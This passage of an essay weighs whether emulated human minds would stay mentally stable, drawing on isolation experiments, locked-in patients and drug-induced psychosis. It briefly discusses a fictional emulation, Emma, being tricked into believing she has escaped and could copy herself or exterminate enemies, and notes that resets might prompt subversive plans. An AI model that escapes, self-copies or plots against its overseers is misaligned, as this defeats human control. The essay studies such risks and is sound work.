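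Sixty-five of them, or 37 percent, came out early. Most complained of boredom and restlessness, and quite a few tried to take back their request to leave immediately after making it. Fourteen gave up during the last 24 hours. These men knew the isolation would last four days, but in the dark they could not tell how much time was left. An emulation with a fixed term would therefore need a clock it could trust, since an end date helps only if it can track the time remaining.

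The men who stayed did not enjoy it either, but their stress was moderate on average. Afterwards each man picked the word that best described how he had felt in the cubicle, on a scale where "wonderful" scored 0, "indifferent" 48, "timid" 57 and "frightened" 83. The isolated men averaged about 50, compared with 24 for the others. A few had much worse experiences. Some thought someone was hiding in the room, or were convinced that the researchers had flashed pictures on the walls.

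The visions turned out to be less alarming than they had seemed at McGill. Soldiers from the comparison group reported visions as often, and as vivid, after a short time in the dark as the isolated men did during four days of isolation. The isolated men did worse than the others on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, including a test of vigilance. When they came out, they did not see the warped surfaces that earlier studies had described, and only one or two still felt tense or apprehensive the next day.

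Myers and colleagues also checked whether expectation could explain their results by putting another 120 soldiers in the cubicles for half an hour and asking them to predict what four days would be like. These men predicted the isolated men's general mood almost exactly. But of the 23 kinds of experience on the questionnaire, such as worry, anger and vivid dreams, they were right about only five, and the results contradicted them on eight. Orne, by contrast, had found that people asked to guess gave answers remarkably like those of real volunteers. The army's data are more detailed, though half an hour in a cubicle may not convey everything that four days of subtle hints would. It seems most likely that isolation has real effects of its own, which are unpleasant but seldom dramatic in screened volunteers, and that frightening preparations make them worse.

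Later research fits this. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) reports an experiment in which people had more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after a short stay in a deprivation chamber, especially if they were already prone to hallucinate. The researchers had given them a panic button, so Orne's objection applies here too. In a 2004 study, healthy people who wore a blindfold for 96 hours had visual hallucinations. Yet *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* (Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill, 1991) describes restricted stimulation as widely regarded as beneficial. Reduced input can evidently alarm people or benefit them, depending on the setting.

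The goggles may also explain the difference between the McGill study and the army study. The McGill students received plenty of unchanging, patternless light and noise. Myers and colleagues tried frosted goggles but chose darkness instead because they thought it less uncomfortable. If they were right, a blurred, monotonous virtual world could be harder to bear than none, and builders who could not yet supply convincing vision might do better to let an emulation close its eyes.

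### Warning signs and accidents

Like Mars-500, the army study found early signs of who would struggle. In the later part of the study, when the men had been isolated for four hours, researchers asked them what time it was. Those who went on to leave early overestimated the time that had passed by an average of 3.7 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for those who stayed. The men who left early were also more restless on the second day and tended to be younger. A project could look for these signs by isolating volunteers for a few days, without relying on what they said about their own toughness.

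Isolation also made the men easier to influence. They wanted to hear information even when it contradicted their beliefs, and simple propaganda swayed the less intelligent of them. An emulation with very little input would depend heavily on whoever controlled the remaining channel, whether its operators or someone who had broken in.

If a minor fault cut off a fast emulation's virtual senses, the emulation could live through the equivalent of all four days of the army experiment before anyone noticed. The soldiers at least knew that someone was listening on an intercom and would let them out. Builders could prevent this by making the emulation pause automatically whenever its sensory input stops.

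### What locked-in patients say about their lives

Unlike volunteers in a cubicle, people with locked-in syndrome cannot get up and leave. The usual cause is a stroke low in the brainstem, which paralyses the limbs and takes away speech but leaves the person fully conscious. In the classic form, patients can move only their eyelids and look up and down. They communicate by blinking to pick out letters or by answering yes-or-no questions. Once their condition is stable, more than 80 percent of patients live at least another ten years.

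Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 answered enough questions to be included. The patients rated their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period of their own lives, to +5, the best period before their paralysis. With these endpoints, a high rating is less likely to mean only that a patient is doing well for someone in their condition.

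Forty-seven of the 65, or 72 percent, gave a score of zero or more, which the researchers counted as happy. Their median was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4, so at least half of the unhappy patients were at or near the worst they had ever felt. Patients were more likely to be happy if they had been locked in for longer, had no anxiety and had recovered some speech. Unhappy patients were less satisfied with their mobility, their recreation and their ability to cope with events. Income, religion and having a partner made no detectable difference.

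Many of these patients were less cut off than the name of their condition suggests. Fifty-five percent had regained some speech and 70 percent some movement in a limb. In this survey, happiness did not always come with a firm wish to live. Only half of the happy patients wanted doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped, compared with 14 percent of the unhappy ones. Four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

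*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) used the same scale to follow patients over six years. It left out people who had recovered much movement. The table shows how many patients the two surveys lost at each stage.

| | Bruno and colleagues | Rousseau and colleagues, 2007 | Rousseau and colleagues, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who received the questionnaire | 168 | 197 | 67 |
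| Patients who returned it | 91 | 67 | 39 |
| Patients in the main result on well-being | 65 | 46 | 39 |
| Median score | +3 among the happy, −4 among the unhappy | +1.5 | +3 |

Thirty patients rated their lives both times. Eleven gave a higher rating the second time, ten gave the same rating and nine gave a lower one, so there was no significant change overall. The median may have risen partly because of which patients were still answering. Eleven of the 39 who replied in 2013 had physically deteriorated in the meantime, for example by needing a feeding tube or developing chronic pain, but their scores were not significantly lower than the others'.

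Both teams found their patients through the same association at about the same time, so the surveys probably include many of the same people and should not count as independent confirmation. But studies in other countries have had similar results. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found that most of the studies reported reasonable psychological well-being among patients, sometimes close to that of healthy people. In the studies that included the question, between 27 and 68 percent of patients had thought about suicide or euthanasia.

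### The patients who did not answer

The 72 percent figure leaves out most of the people Bruno and colleagues invited. The 47 happy patients were 28 percent of those invited, so the true share among members of the association could be anywhere from 28 percent, if everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, to 89 percent, if everyone missing was happy. It is probably below 72 percent. Patients who replied but skipped the questions on well-being were in more pain than the others, and someone in despair is less likely to spend hours blinking out answers to a questionnaire. Most patients also needed a carer's help to answer, and may not have wanted to seem ungrateful.

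Even if the lowest figure is right, and only a quarter of people who lose nearly all movement rate their lives at or above the midpoint between their best and worst times, paralysis does not in itself make a mind miserable. An emulation project could manage with a quarter of its candidates, but it would have trouble identifying them in advance. Together, the variables that Bruno and colleagues measured explained only 38 percent of the variation in well-being, and several of them, such as anxiety, describe how patients felt after they fell ill.

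### Adapting by coming to value other things

Healthy people expect to cope badly with being locked in. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites research in which 35.8 percent of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they became locked in, and 38.9 percent were unsure. The carers and health workers in Yoshiki and colleagues' review also rated patients' well-being lower than the patients did. Outsiders' intuitions about life without a working body, including Dourado's, may be too gloomy in the same way.

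However, Bruno and colleagues thought that well-being might take as long as a year to settle, and suggested that doctors ask newly paralysed patients who want to die to wait until then. They could not be certain that patients became happier with time, since unhappy patients might die sooner and leave a happier group of survivors. If time does help, a test lasting a few subjective weeks could reject an emulation that would later have been content. But in a longer test, the operators would be asking the emulation to live through the worst part based on surveys of people in a different condition. Unlike a hospital treating a patient, they could at least pause a copy that asked to stop, and leave open whether to run it again.

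Some patients adapt by caring less about what is now impossible and more about what remains, or by changing their idea of a good life. Psychologists call this a response shift. It is healthy in a patient but could be a problem in an emulation. Salamon argued for emulation on the grounds that its values would be known, because they would be those of an actual person. An emulation that stayed happy by revising its values might be stable and yet no longer want what its original wanted. After it had settled in, operators would have to ask it about its commitments again, as well as about its mood.

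### Using paralysed people as evidence about uploads

In a 2023 online debate about uploading, one participant wrote that an upload would need the illusion of a body and a comprehensible environment to stay sane or communicate at all. Another called this an overstatement, writing that people whose injuries leave them unable to move or feel most of their bodies are unhappy about it, but "they are neither insane nor unable to communicate". The first participant called this a fair point, but replied that few people are completely locked in with no rich sensory input, and that nobody is sure what is going on in those who are.

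The commenter was right that people can keep their sanity without moving, and the surveys suggest that many are happier than the comment allowed. But the evidence comes only from patients who can communicate. In total locked-in syndrome, the eyes are paralysed too. Rousseau and colleagues could not include these patients in their survey, because they had no way to answer the questions. Brain-computer interfaces, which take commands directly from the brain, could let some of these patients answer. Bruno and colleagues mentioned them in 2011 as an advance they expected.

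Responses from locked-in patients who can answer suggest that communication matters a great deal. In Rousseau and colleagues' survey, those who relied on a yes-or-no code had a median score of +2 in 2013, compared with +3 for the others, although this difference disappeared after adjusting for suicidal thoughts. Yoshiki and colleagues also found that communication aids and recovered speech were associated with better well-being. An emulation might be better off than most locked-in patients in this respect, because it could speak fluently from its first day if its builders connected the parts of its brain that control speech to a virtual voice.

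In other respects, an emulation could be much worse off than a paralysed person. Locked-in patients can hear, and usually see. Many can feel someone holding their hand, because the usual injury does more damage to the pathways that carry commands to the muscles than to those that carry sensation to the brain. Even a person whose spinal cord is severed at the neck can feel their face, and their brain receives signals from the heart and gut through the vagus nerve, which does not run through the spinal cord. Hormones also reach the brain in the blood. Paralysed people are therefore good evidence that a mind can do without movement, but poor evidence that it can do without a body.

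### What a virtual body would have to supply

The human evidence suggests that an emulation would at least need sights and sounds that change and have a pattern, since the McGill students had plenty of light but found it unbearable to see nothing in it. It would also need a dependable way to talk to other people and some control over what it senses, such as by turning its head or reaching for a cup. Locked-in patients can live for years with very little of this control, but those who were dissatisfied with their mobility and recreation were more often unhappy.

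The signals from inside the body are harder to provide, because they have to respond to the brain. When a person is frightened, the brain makes the heart beat faster and senses the faster beat, and both settle down together. If an emulation received only a recording of a calm heartbeat, it would feel its heart keep the same steady pace even when it was frightened, and nobody knows whether that would be soothing, disturbing or hardly noticeable. The virtual body would therefore need working models of at least the heart, lungs, gut and glands, which respond to signals from the emulated brain and send signals back. Builders could measure how the volunteer's heart rate, breathing and hormone levels changed over several weeks before the scan, and adjust the models to match.

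Missing signals and wrong signals could do different kinds of harm. An emulation with no stomach might never feel hungry and might not mind, but one whose virtual stomach signaled hunger that no virtual meal could relieve might be in torment. A hormonal fault would be harder to find than a visual one, because a person can say that the left half of a room is missing but may experience a hormonal fault only as dread or exhaustion. The emulation might blame its work or its operators for these feelings, and the operators might mistake its illness for a reaction to its situation.

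No group of people can show how a mind would fare without any of these signals, because people can't live without a heartbeat or hormones. Builders could learn something by emulating animals first, removing one bodily signal at a time and watching for changes in sleep, feeding and fear. But an emulated mouse could not report feeling unreal, so some answers would have to come from the first human emulation.

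## Healthy people made ill by small changes in brain chemistry

An emulation with an excellent virtual body could still fall ill if its builders made small errors in modelling the brain's chemistry. Any faithful copy would also inherit the human capacity for mental disorder. Some diseases and medicines that alter part of the brain's chemistry but leave its wiring largely unchanged show how serious such errors could be. They have made mentally healthy people deluded, manic or unable to stop gambling. Most recovered once doctors dealt with the cause.

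### Antibodies against one receptor

Receptors are proteins that let a cell respond to particular chemicals. NMDA receptors respond to glutamate, the main chemical that neurons use to excite one another, and help strengthen connections between neurons during learning. In anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, the immune system makes antibodies against these receptors, sometimes because of an ovarian tumour or a viral infection. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Immunopathological mechanisms in autoimmune encephalitis* that the antibodies link receptors together on the neuron's surface. The neuron then draws the receptors inside, where they no longer pick up signals.

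The damage is very selective. *In vivo effects of antibodies from patients with anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis* reports that, in laboratory studies, patients' antibodies removed NMDA receptors but did not change other glutamate receptors, the number of connections between neurons or the number of cells that survived. The receptors came back when the antibodies were gone.

Al-Diwani, Handel and colleagues (2019), in *The psychopathology of NMDAR-antibody encephalitis in adults*, gathered published reports on 1,100 patients. Ninety-five percent had psychiatric symptoms, and 5 percent had no other symptoms. Among the 464 patients whose doctors had described their mental state in some detail, 67 percent were psychotic, 47 percent had disturbed moods and 30 percent had catatonia, in which a person may stop moving or speaking. Only about a third of the patients who had brain scans had abnormal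 results. Doctors tend to publish striking cases, so the true rate of psychosis may be lower. According to *Considerations of psychotic symptomatology in anti‐NMDA encephalitis*, most patients have no psychiatric history, so the disease does not just bring out an existing illness.

Most patients recover, but slowly. Titulaer, McCracken and colleagues, in *Treatment and prognostic factors for long-term outcome* (2013), followed 501 patients, nearly all of whom had drugs to calm the immune system or surgery to remove a tumour. Thirty died within two years. Of the 252 patients assessed at two years, 81 percent had slight disability at most. Some patients took up to 18 months to recover, and about 12 percent relapsed within two years. Others have lasting cognitive or psychiatric problems, according to the review *Anti-NMDA Receptor Encephalitis*.

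The loss of one type of receptor seems to be the main cause of the disease, but the disease doesn't show the effects of that loss alone. Most patients also develop seizures or strange movements, and Lu and colleagues think inflammation may contribute.

### Steroids prescribed for other illnesses

Corticosteroids are medicines that act like cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands release under stress. Doctors prescribe them for asthma, arthritis and many other conditions. They also act on receptors in parts of the brain involved in memory, fear and self-control. *A Severe Manic Episode Induced by Corticosteroid Treatment* says that nobody fully understands how corticosteroids cause psychiatric symptoms, but that they probably disturb the body's own stress hormones as well as dopamine and serotonin.

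*Neuropsychiatric Adverse Effects of Synthetic Glucocorticoids*, which pooled 49 studies, found depression in 22 percent of patients taking these steroids, delirium in 16 percent and mania in 11 percent. The mania figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 2 to 46 percent. Being ill is depressing in itself, but the patients scored higher for depression than people not taking steroids.

The dose makes a large difference. *A Severe Manic Episode Induced by Corticosteroid Treatment* cites research in which psychiatric symptoms affected 1.3 percent of patients taking less than 40 milligrams of prednisone a day and 18.4 percent of those taking more than 80. These rates are hard to reconcile with the pooled ones unless the older research counted only the worse reactions. This is plausible because Gostoli, Carrozzino and colleagues (2025), in *Corticosteroid-induced manic and/or psychotic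 symptoms*, quote averages of 6 percent for severe reactions and 28 percent for mild to moderate ones.

Symptoms usually start within three or four days, but they can take much longer. *Corticosteroid induced mania with psychotic symptoms* (Gomes Tavares, Viseu De Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) describes a 70-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who took 20 milligrams of prednisone a day. In the third month she came to believe people were persecuting her, and she destroyed a neighbour's property. One man in Gostoli and colleagues' review became manic after 14 years on a low dose, though he also had a genetic disease that can affect the brain.

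García Moreno, De Cos Milas and colleagues (2024) say in *Corticosteroid-induced mania, review and case report* that the mania lasts three weeks on average and that more than 90 percent of patients recover completely. Doctors can usually help by lowering the steroid dose. If an emulation's builders had set its stress hormones too high by mistake, it would be like a patient on steroids whose doctor did not know about the prescription.

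### Compulsions caused by dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, and drugs called dopamine agonists stimulate dopamine receptors in place of the missing dopamine. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. These patients did not have healthy brains to begin with, but the side effects are relevant because they affect judgement. *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* reports a comparatively high risk of these compulsions with drugs that act on one type of dopamine receptor, D3.

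Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, interviewed 411 patients every year for up to five years. Among patients who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5 percent of those who ever took a dopamine agonist developed one within five years, compared with 12.4 percent of those who never took one. The estimate for patients who never took one is based on few people, and the true rate could be as high as 30 percent. Risk was higher with larger doses and longer treatment. Doctors chose who got the drugs, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the disorders gradually went away when patients stopped taking agonists, which is good evidence that the drugs caused them. Stopping the drugs can also cause a withdrawal syndrome.

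Surveys of a single point in time find fewer cases. In *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, 12.7 percent of 613 patients had an impulse control disorder, compared with 1.6 percent of people without Parkinson's. Some of the compulsions are less dramatic than gambling. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* found binge eating in 23 percent of patients and excessive devotion to hobbies in 15 percent, but pathological gambling in only 4 percent.

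Someone with one of these compulsions can still hold a conversation and remember their family. An emulation with a similar fault might pass every test of memory and personality and still take reckless risks with whatever its operators had put it in charge of.

### Fast signals and slow changes

Builders could easily make errors of this kind, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an April 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder. A scan records how one brain is wired, but builders also need the rules by which neurons respond and change. The memo sorts these rules by how fast they work.

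| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| A neuron responds to its inputs | Milliseconds |
| A connection briefly strengthens or weakens with use | Tenths of a second to seconds |
| A connection strengthens or weakens for longer | Minutes to hours |
| Connections form and disappear | Days to weeks |

For decades, biologists have had good equations for the fastest process. The slower ones depend on more complicated molecular machinery, and biologists understand them less well. Researchers cannot follow individual connections through a whole living brain for days, because any imaging sharp enough to show them destroys the tissue.

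djbinder also argues that the slow rules are easier to upset. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme has a measurable effect on how people think. By contrast, people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still talk and reason. An emulation with slightly wrong slow rules would therefore probably be coherent, but it would drift away from its original much as a person might after taking a drug for years. It would be recognisably the same person, with a different personality and different emotional reactions. The memo says uploading might well produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

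Millions of people take antidepressants for years and remain good at their jobs, and about 99 in 100 patients on low doses of prednisone had none of the psychiatric symptoms counted in the older research. Small errors in emulating brain chemistry may usually be harmless too, but nobody knows how large the errors would be or which ones matter.

The contrast between robust fast signals and fragile slow rules is also too simple. NMDA receptors carry fast signals as well as helping with learning, so the encephalitis could do its harm through either role. The patients who lost brain tissue show that a brain can do without some of its cells, but not that it can cope with the same small error in all of them, which a wrong rule would produce.

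A scan could miss such an error. According to the memo, electron microscopes show the shape of a connection but cannot distinguish between types of receptor. If a team used only an electron microscope to scan the brain of a patient at the height of anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, the wiring diagram might look healthy. Fluorescent antibodies can label receptors, but only about 20 kinds of protein per sample, and the builders would have to know beforehand which ones to label.

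### An emulation that cannot form memories

The first emulations might lack the slow rules. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online discussion of a plan by the researcher known as davidad to upload people before 2040, davidad wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Another participant recalled him comparing such an upload to the patient H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and for the rest of his life he could form almost no new lasting memories of events. H.M. could still learn some skills by practice, but an emulation with no long-term changes could not.

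The participants disagreed about how useful it would be. One imagined uploading a student gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam, and guessed that the upload would do about as well as the student. Another replied that the student had done most of the figuring out during months of practice. On this view, an upload of a great physicist would know a lot of physics but could not produce new research, because each new idea has to build on the last.

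People need to learn in order to cope. Infantrymen in Normandy were frightened and clumsy until they had learned which sounds were dangerous, and people with locked-in syndrome may need a year to settle into their new lives. An emulation that could not learn might seem unusually stable, since it could not brood on last month's grievances, but it would find its situation as strange on the hundredth day as on the first. It also could not come to trust its operators by seeing them keep their promises.

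The same is true to a lesser degree of an emulation that learns slightly wrongly. People take days or months to recover from a shock, and scientists understand the learning rules that operate over that timescale least. An emulation could be as calm as its original on the first day but recover from setbacks much more slowly.

### Finding and correcting the errors

Defenders of emulation can reply that brains tolerate a lot of damage if it is spread thinly enough, and that builders would practise on animals before risking a person. One commenter in the 2023 discussion wanted to finish emulating the worm *C. elegans* first, to find out which details matter. The memo predicts that builders will emulate at least one complete mouse, and possibly monkeys, before a human. Builders could also grow small lumps of human brain tissue, record their activity, then slice and scan them to check whether a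 model built from the scans behaves the same way.

The philosopher Anders Sandberg, another participant, added that when human minds go wrong, they usually do so in ways we recognise. Builders could also examine an emulation much more easily than a doctor can examine a patient's brain. If they found that one kind of receptor was too weak, they could correct it everywhere at once. The medical cases support the idea that such faults can be reversed, since most of the patients got better when doctors removed the antibodies or the drug. djbinder also thinks people differ mostly in their wiring, so rules worked out for one emulation would largely work for the next.

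However, this research has barely begun. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for nearly forty years, but the best model of the whole animal still cannot learn. Nobody has tried to work out the full set of rules by which even one type of neuron changes. By the memo's rough estimate, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. It is unclear how many the builders would need.

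Slow changes in mood or judgement would be the hardest errors to find. If the patients in Corvol and colleagues' study had developed compulsions at a steady rate, about 13 percent of those taking dopamine agonists would have had one by the end of the first year. A one-year test would then have caught only about a quarter of the cases that appeared within five years. The actual share would probably have been smaller, because the risk grew with the length of treatment.

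A longer test would be expensive. The memo estimates that an early emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, at no more than five times normal speed. At that cost and top speed, five subjective years would take a year of clock time and cost about $350 million. Much faster emulations would make long tests practical, but the memo does not predict them soon.

Doctors miss these problems even when they know what drug a patient is taking. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* warns that neurologists may overlook the compulsions. Gostoli and colleagues say that the effects of steroids are often subtle and that doctors notice them only when they are severe. Manic patients may feel wonderful and see no reason to tell a doctor.

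An emulation's builders would have no drug label to warn them. They also could not compare the emulation with its original if the scan had destroyed the original's brain. Even a living original would have led a different life since the scan, so some differences would be normal. If an emulation became suspicious and irritable in its third year, it might have a fault in its learning rules, or it might have good reason to be suspicious. Running more copies would not show which, because they would all share any fault.

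### Suffering in faulty versions

Each test of a faulty emulation might also make someone suffer. The patients with encephalitis were frightened, aggressive or depressed, and an emulation with a comparable fault might be too. If builders needed twenty attempts to get the slow rules right and tested each for a subjective year, they could put a sentient mind through twenty years of mental illness. Catatonic patients may hardly move or speak, so an observer who judged a catatonic emulation by its behaviour could mistake severe illness for calm.

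Testing on animals first would protect people but might harm the animals. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with living animals. If builders would need a strong reason to make a living mouse ill for months, they should probably have one before doing the same to an emulated mouse.

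Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, name two dangers for AI developers to avoid, creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. With early emulations, avoiding one danger makes the other harder to avoid. Long tests are the best way to find out whether an emulation can be trusted, but if it is ill, they prolong its suffering. Builders could reduce the conflict by checking the learning rules on small pieces of tissue for as long as possible, and by stopping a test at the first clear sign of distress. Stopping early would teach them less about how distress develops, but they would already know that something was wrong.

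### What choosing a steady original can achieve

Choosing carefully whom to emulate would only partly protect the emulation against these faults. It might help most with compulsions, since *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* lists depression, family history, alcohol use and certain personality traits among the risk factors. Past psychiatric illness also makes a bad reaction to steroids more likely. But *Corticosteroid-Induced Mania After Previous Tolerance of Higher Doses* reports that studies have found no accurate predictors of such reactions, and the patient it describes had previously tolerated higher doses. Screening for past psychiatric illness would give little protection against the encephalitis, since most patients had no such history.

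The fourth step of the resilience argument, that a faithful emulation keeps the traits that made its original hardy, therefore depends heavily on how faithful the emulation is. A volunteer who has stayed calm through years of danger has shown how one brain behaves with its own chemistry. If the builders change that chemistry by mistake, the emulation is a slightly different brain from the one that stayed calm, and in these patients slight differences were sometimes enough to cause psychosis. Until builders can show that an emulation learns and recovers as its original did, improving the model would probably help more than finding a hardier volunteer.

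## Imagined emulations that are copied, reset and deleted

Even a flawless emulation would live under conditions that no human has experienced. Its operators could start it a thousand times from one scan, erase its last year, or run it for centuries. Writers on the subject have therefore had to invent examples. Two of the most detailed are Emma, from a philosophy paper, and MMAcevedo, from a short story. They illustrate what could happen, but they are not evidence of what would, because their authors chose the outcomes. They are still useful because readers can compare each condition they describe with the closest human experience.

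### Emma, a composite of thousands of volunteers

Bradley and Saad set their story in 2080 at a company called OpenMind. The company scans the brains of thousands of high-functioning people who eagerly volunteered, and builds Emma largely by averaging them. Emma needs the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her thoughts even resemble a dream or a psychosis, and about another million before she can think coherently.

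OpenMind then tests Emma by tricking her into believing that she has escaped into the real world and can copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It also puts her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether she keeps the goals it wants her to have. She sometimes abandons them at first, but rarely does after more adjustments. This stage takes about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. Copies of Emma then spend another ten billion subjective years in group tests before OpenMind releases her for general use.

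Bradley and Saad wrote the story to show how many wrongs a company could commit while making an emulation safe. They say it does not predict how companies would treat a typical emulation. Emma is also a poor example for the resilience argument, which depends on copying a person who has already proved steady. She was instead based on an average of volunteers' brains. The volunteers may have been very hardy, but nobody knows whether an average of hardy brains would be hardy. Emma ends up steady because engineers kept changing whatever failed.

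### MMAcevedo, a copy of one man

"Lena", a story by the British writer Sam Hughes (qntm), is written as an encyclopedia article about the first human brain scan to run successfully. The scan, called MMAcevedo, is of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate. Most later scans in the story panic when they start, but MMAcevedo is willing to work, and operators run huge numbers of copies.

MMAcevedo's willingness to work depends on what its operators tell it and how long they run it. They get the best results by saying that the year is 2033, when emulation research would still be new and exciting. If they reveal that Acevedo has died, it becomes dismayed and withdrawn. When it does menial work, the quality drops after 200 to 300 subjective hours, and it revolts within another hundred. It would therefore have passed a one-week trial. At a thousand times normal speed, it would revolt within 24 minutes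 of being started.

The story was not meant as a forecast. MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) discusses a later essay by qntm called "'Lena' isn't about uploading". But real operators might be tempted to tell the same lie about the date, and every copy's cooperation would then depend on a belief that a chance remark could destroy.

### Waking as one of many copies

Someone who wakes from a long coma has to learn from strangers that years have passed and that their body has changed. This is probably the closest people come to waking as a copy. But nobody else can claim the coma patient's marriage, home and past as their own. A copy might find that its original is alive and living with the spouse the copy remembers marrying, or that 999 other copies remember the same wedding.

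The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, while slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. A project could ask its volunteers the same question before scanning them, because a copy that thinks of itself as the original's continuation may take the news better than one that thinks the original has died.

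The survey question was about one traveller with one successor, and no respondent was about to step into the machine. Someone comfortable with being replaced by one copy might still hate sharing a life with hundreds of copies.

### Knowing that deletion is coming

People with a terminal illness also know that they will soon cease to exist, and some of them go on working. *Uncomfortable truth* is by a man with a fatal cancer diagnosis who kept publishing essays and joked in them about the health system. He did not pretend to have made peace with dying early, and wrote of the pain it causes those left behind that "There's no compensating wisdom." His work shows that a person can keep doing good work while in distress until near the end.

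Unlike a dying cancer patient, a copy facing deletion would be healthy, and its operators would have chosen the time for their own convenience and to save money. But it would usually leave behind other copies who shared most of its memories. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

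Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work in an economy of emulations, often tasks that take about a subjective hour. He thinks they would regard their ending as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as death. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he adds that an emulation could agree to the terms before it made the copies, for example that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its computing power.

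A copy that agreed to its own deletion an hour ago probably still agrees, unless the prospect feels different now that it is the one facing deletion. After ten subjective years, this is harder to assume, because the copy may have friends and plans that it did not have when it agreed. Whether an original's consent can bind a copy at all is a separate problem.

### Losing memories in a reset

In transient global amnesia, a person suddenly becomes unable to keep new memories, usually for six to eight hours. According to Sander, Bartsch and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*, patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. They know who they are and can still cook or drive, but they seem perplexed and troubled, and keep asking what time it is and what is going on. Their memory works normally afterwards, but they never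 recover the memories of those hours. Schakelaar (2009), in *Two attacks of transient global amnesia within a year*, says the condition often frightens patients and their families.

A person can lose the memory of an hour without being frightened. In *My hour of memoryless lucidity* (2024), Eric Neyman describes thinking and talking clearly after sedation for dental surgery while remembering almost nothing from a few minutes earlier. He found the experience fascinating. He may have been less troubled than many patients with amnesia because the cause was known and his girlfriend was with him.

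A reset emulation would not be confused in the same way, because it would form new memories normally and notice no gap. To the emulation, it would seem that it had just been saved. It would discover the loss from a calendar, or from a colleague who mentioned a conversation it didn't remember. The loss could also be far larger than in these cases, such as ten years of friendships and skills instead of an afternoon.

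If resets were frequent, the emulation might start to wonder what it had done that its operators wanted it to forget. OpenMind regularly erases Emma's memory, even when she behaves well, to keep her from forming subversive plans. If she found out, she would have a stronger reason to form them.

### Running a thousand times faster

Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that a typical emulation might run at about a thousand times human speed and live through roughly a century in a month. One day outside would feel to it like 2.7 years. Before the telegraph, people posted overseas waited months for a letter from home, and many kept up their work and their attachments. But they aged at the same rate as their families and could eventually sail back. An emulation that said goodbye to a newborn niece could live for a hundred years and find her little more than a month older.

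A fast emulation need not be lonely, because it could have friends who ran at the same speed. Hanson expects emulations to cluster at a few standard speeds, which would make such friendships easy but might also weaken their ties to everyone else. After a subjective century among other fast emulations, a mind could care much more about them than about employers who had said a few sentences to it in that time.

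Running fast could help an emulation stay stable in one way. Hanson points out that slower emulations would see their jobs change before their careers ended. A fast emulation could learn a job, work at it for forty subjective years and retire while the outside world changed little, which would spare it some of the strain of adapting.

### Minds that are centuries old

Old age is the closest human experience to a very long subjective life, and it is encouraging in some ways. Hanson expects older emulations to be more composed, trusting and conscientious than younger ones, and less inclined to lie or commit crimes. Older prisoners of war also tended to have better mental health afterwards. But these prisoners were mostly in their twenties and thirties, and no one is known to have lived past 122.

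Hanson also expects minds to become inflexible. In *More than death fear decay*, he argues that brains, firms and large computer programs adapt by changing their own structure, and that these changes become so entangled that nobody can replace the old parts. A car, by contrast, can run almost indefinitely if its owner replaces worn parts. People likewise shift with age from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, to crystallised intelligence, the ability to apply what they have already learned. Hanson guesses that emulations would become fragile after a few subjective centuries and need to be replaced with fresh scans of young people.

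In Bradley and Saad's fictional example, Emma's performance falls drastically if OpenMind runs her for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. They base this decline on a guess by Hanson, whom they cite, so the example adds no support for his guess.

Several people have challenged the guess. Lemire (2015) disputes it, restating it as a law that all software, including advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. *Why Does Software Rot?* includes a counterexample, a set of Java programming tools that dates from 1998 or earlier and has become more flexible with repeated updates. A commenter in *Can you think of exceptions?* argues that liver and muscle cells also decline with age although their tasks never change, so the brain's decline probably comes from ageing cells too. Hanson himself acknowledges that species living in many environments are an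 exception, since they have kept adapting for eons without losing the ability.

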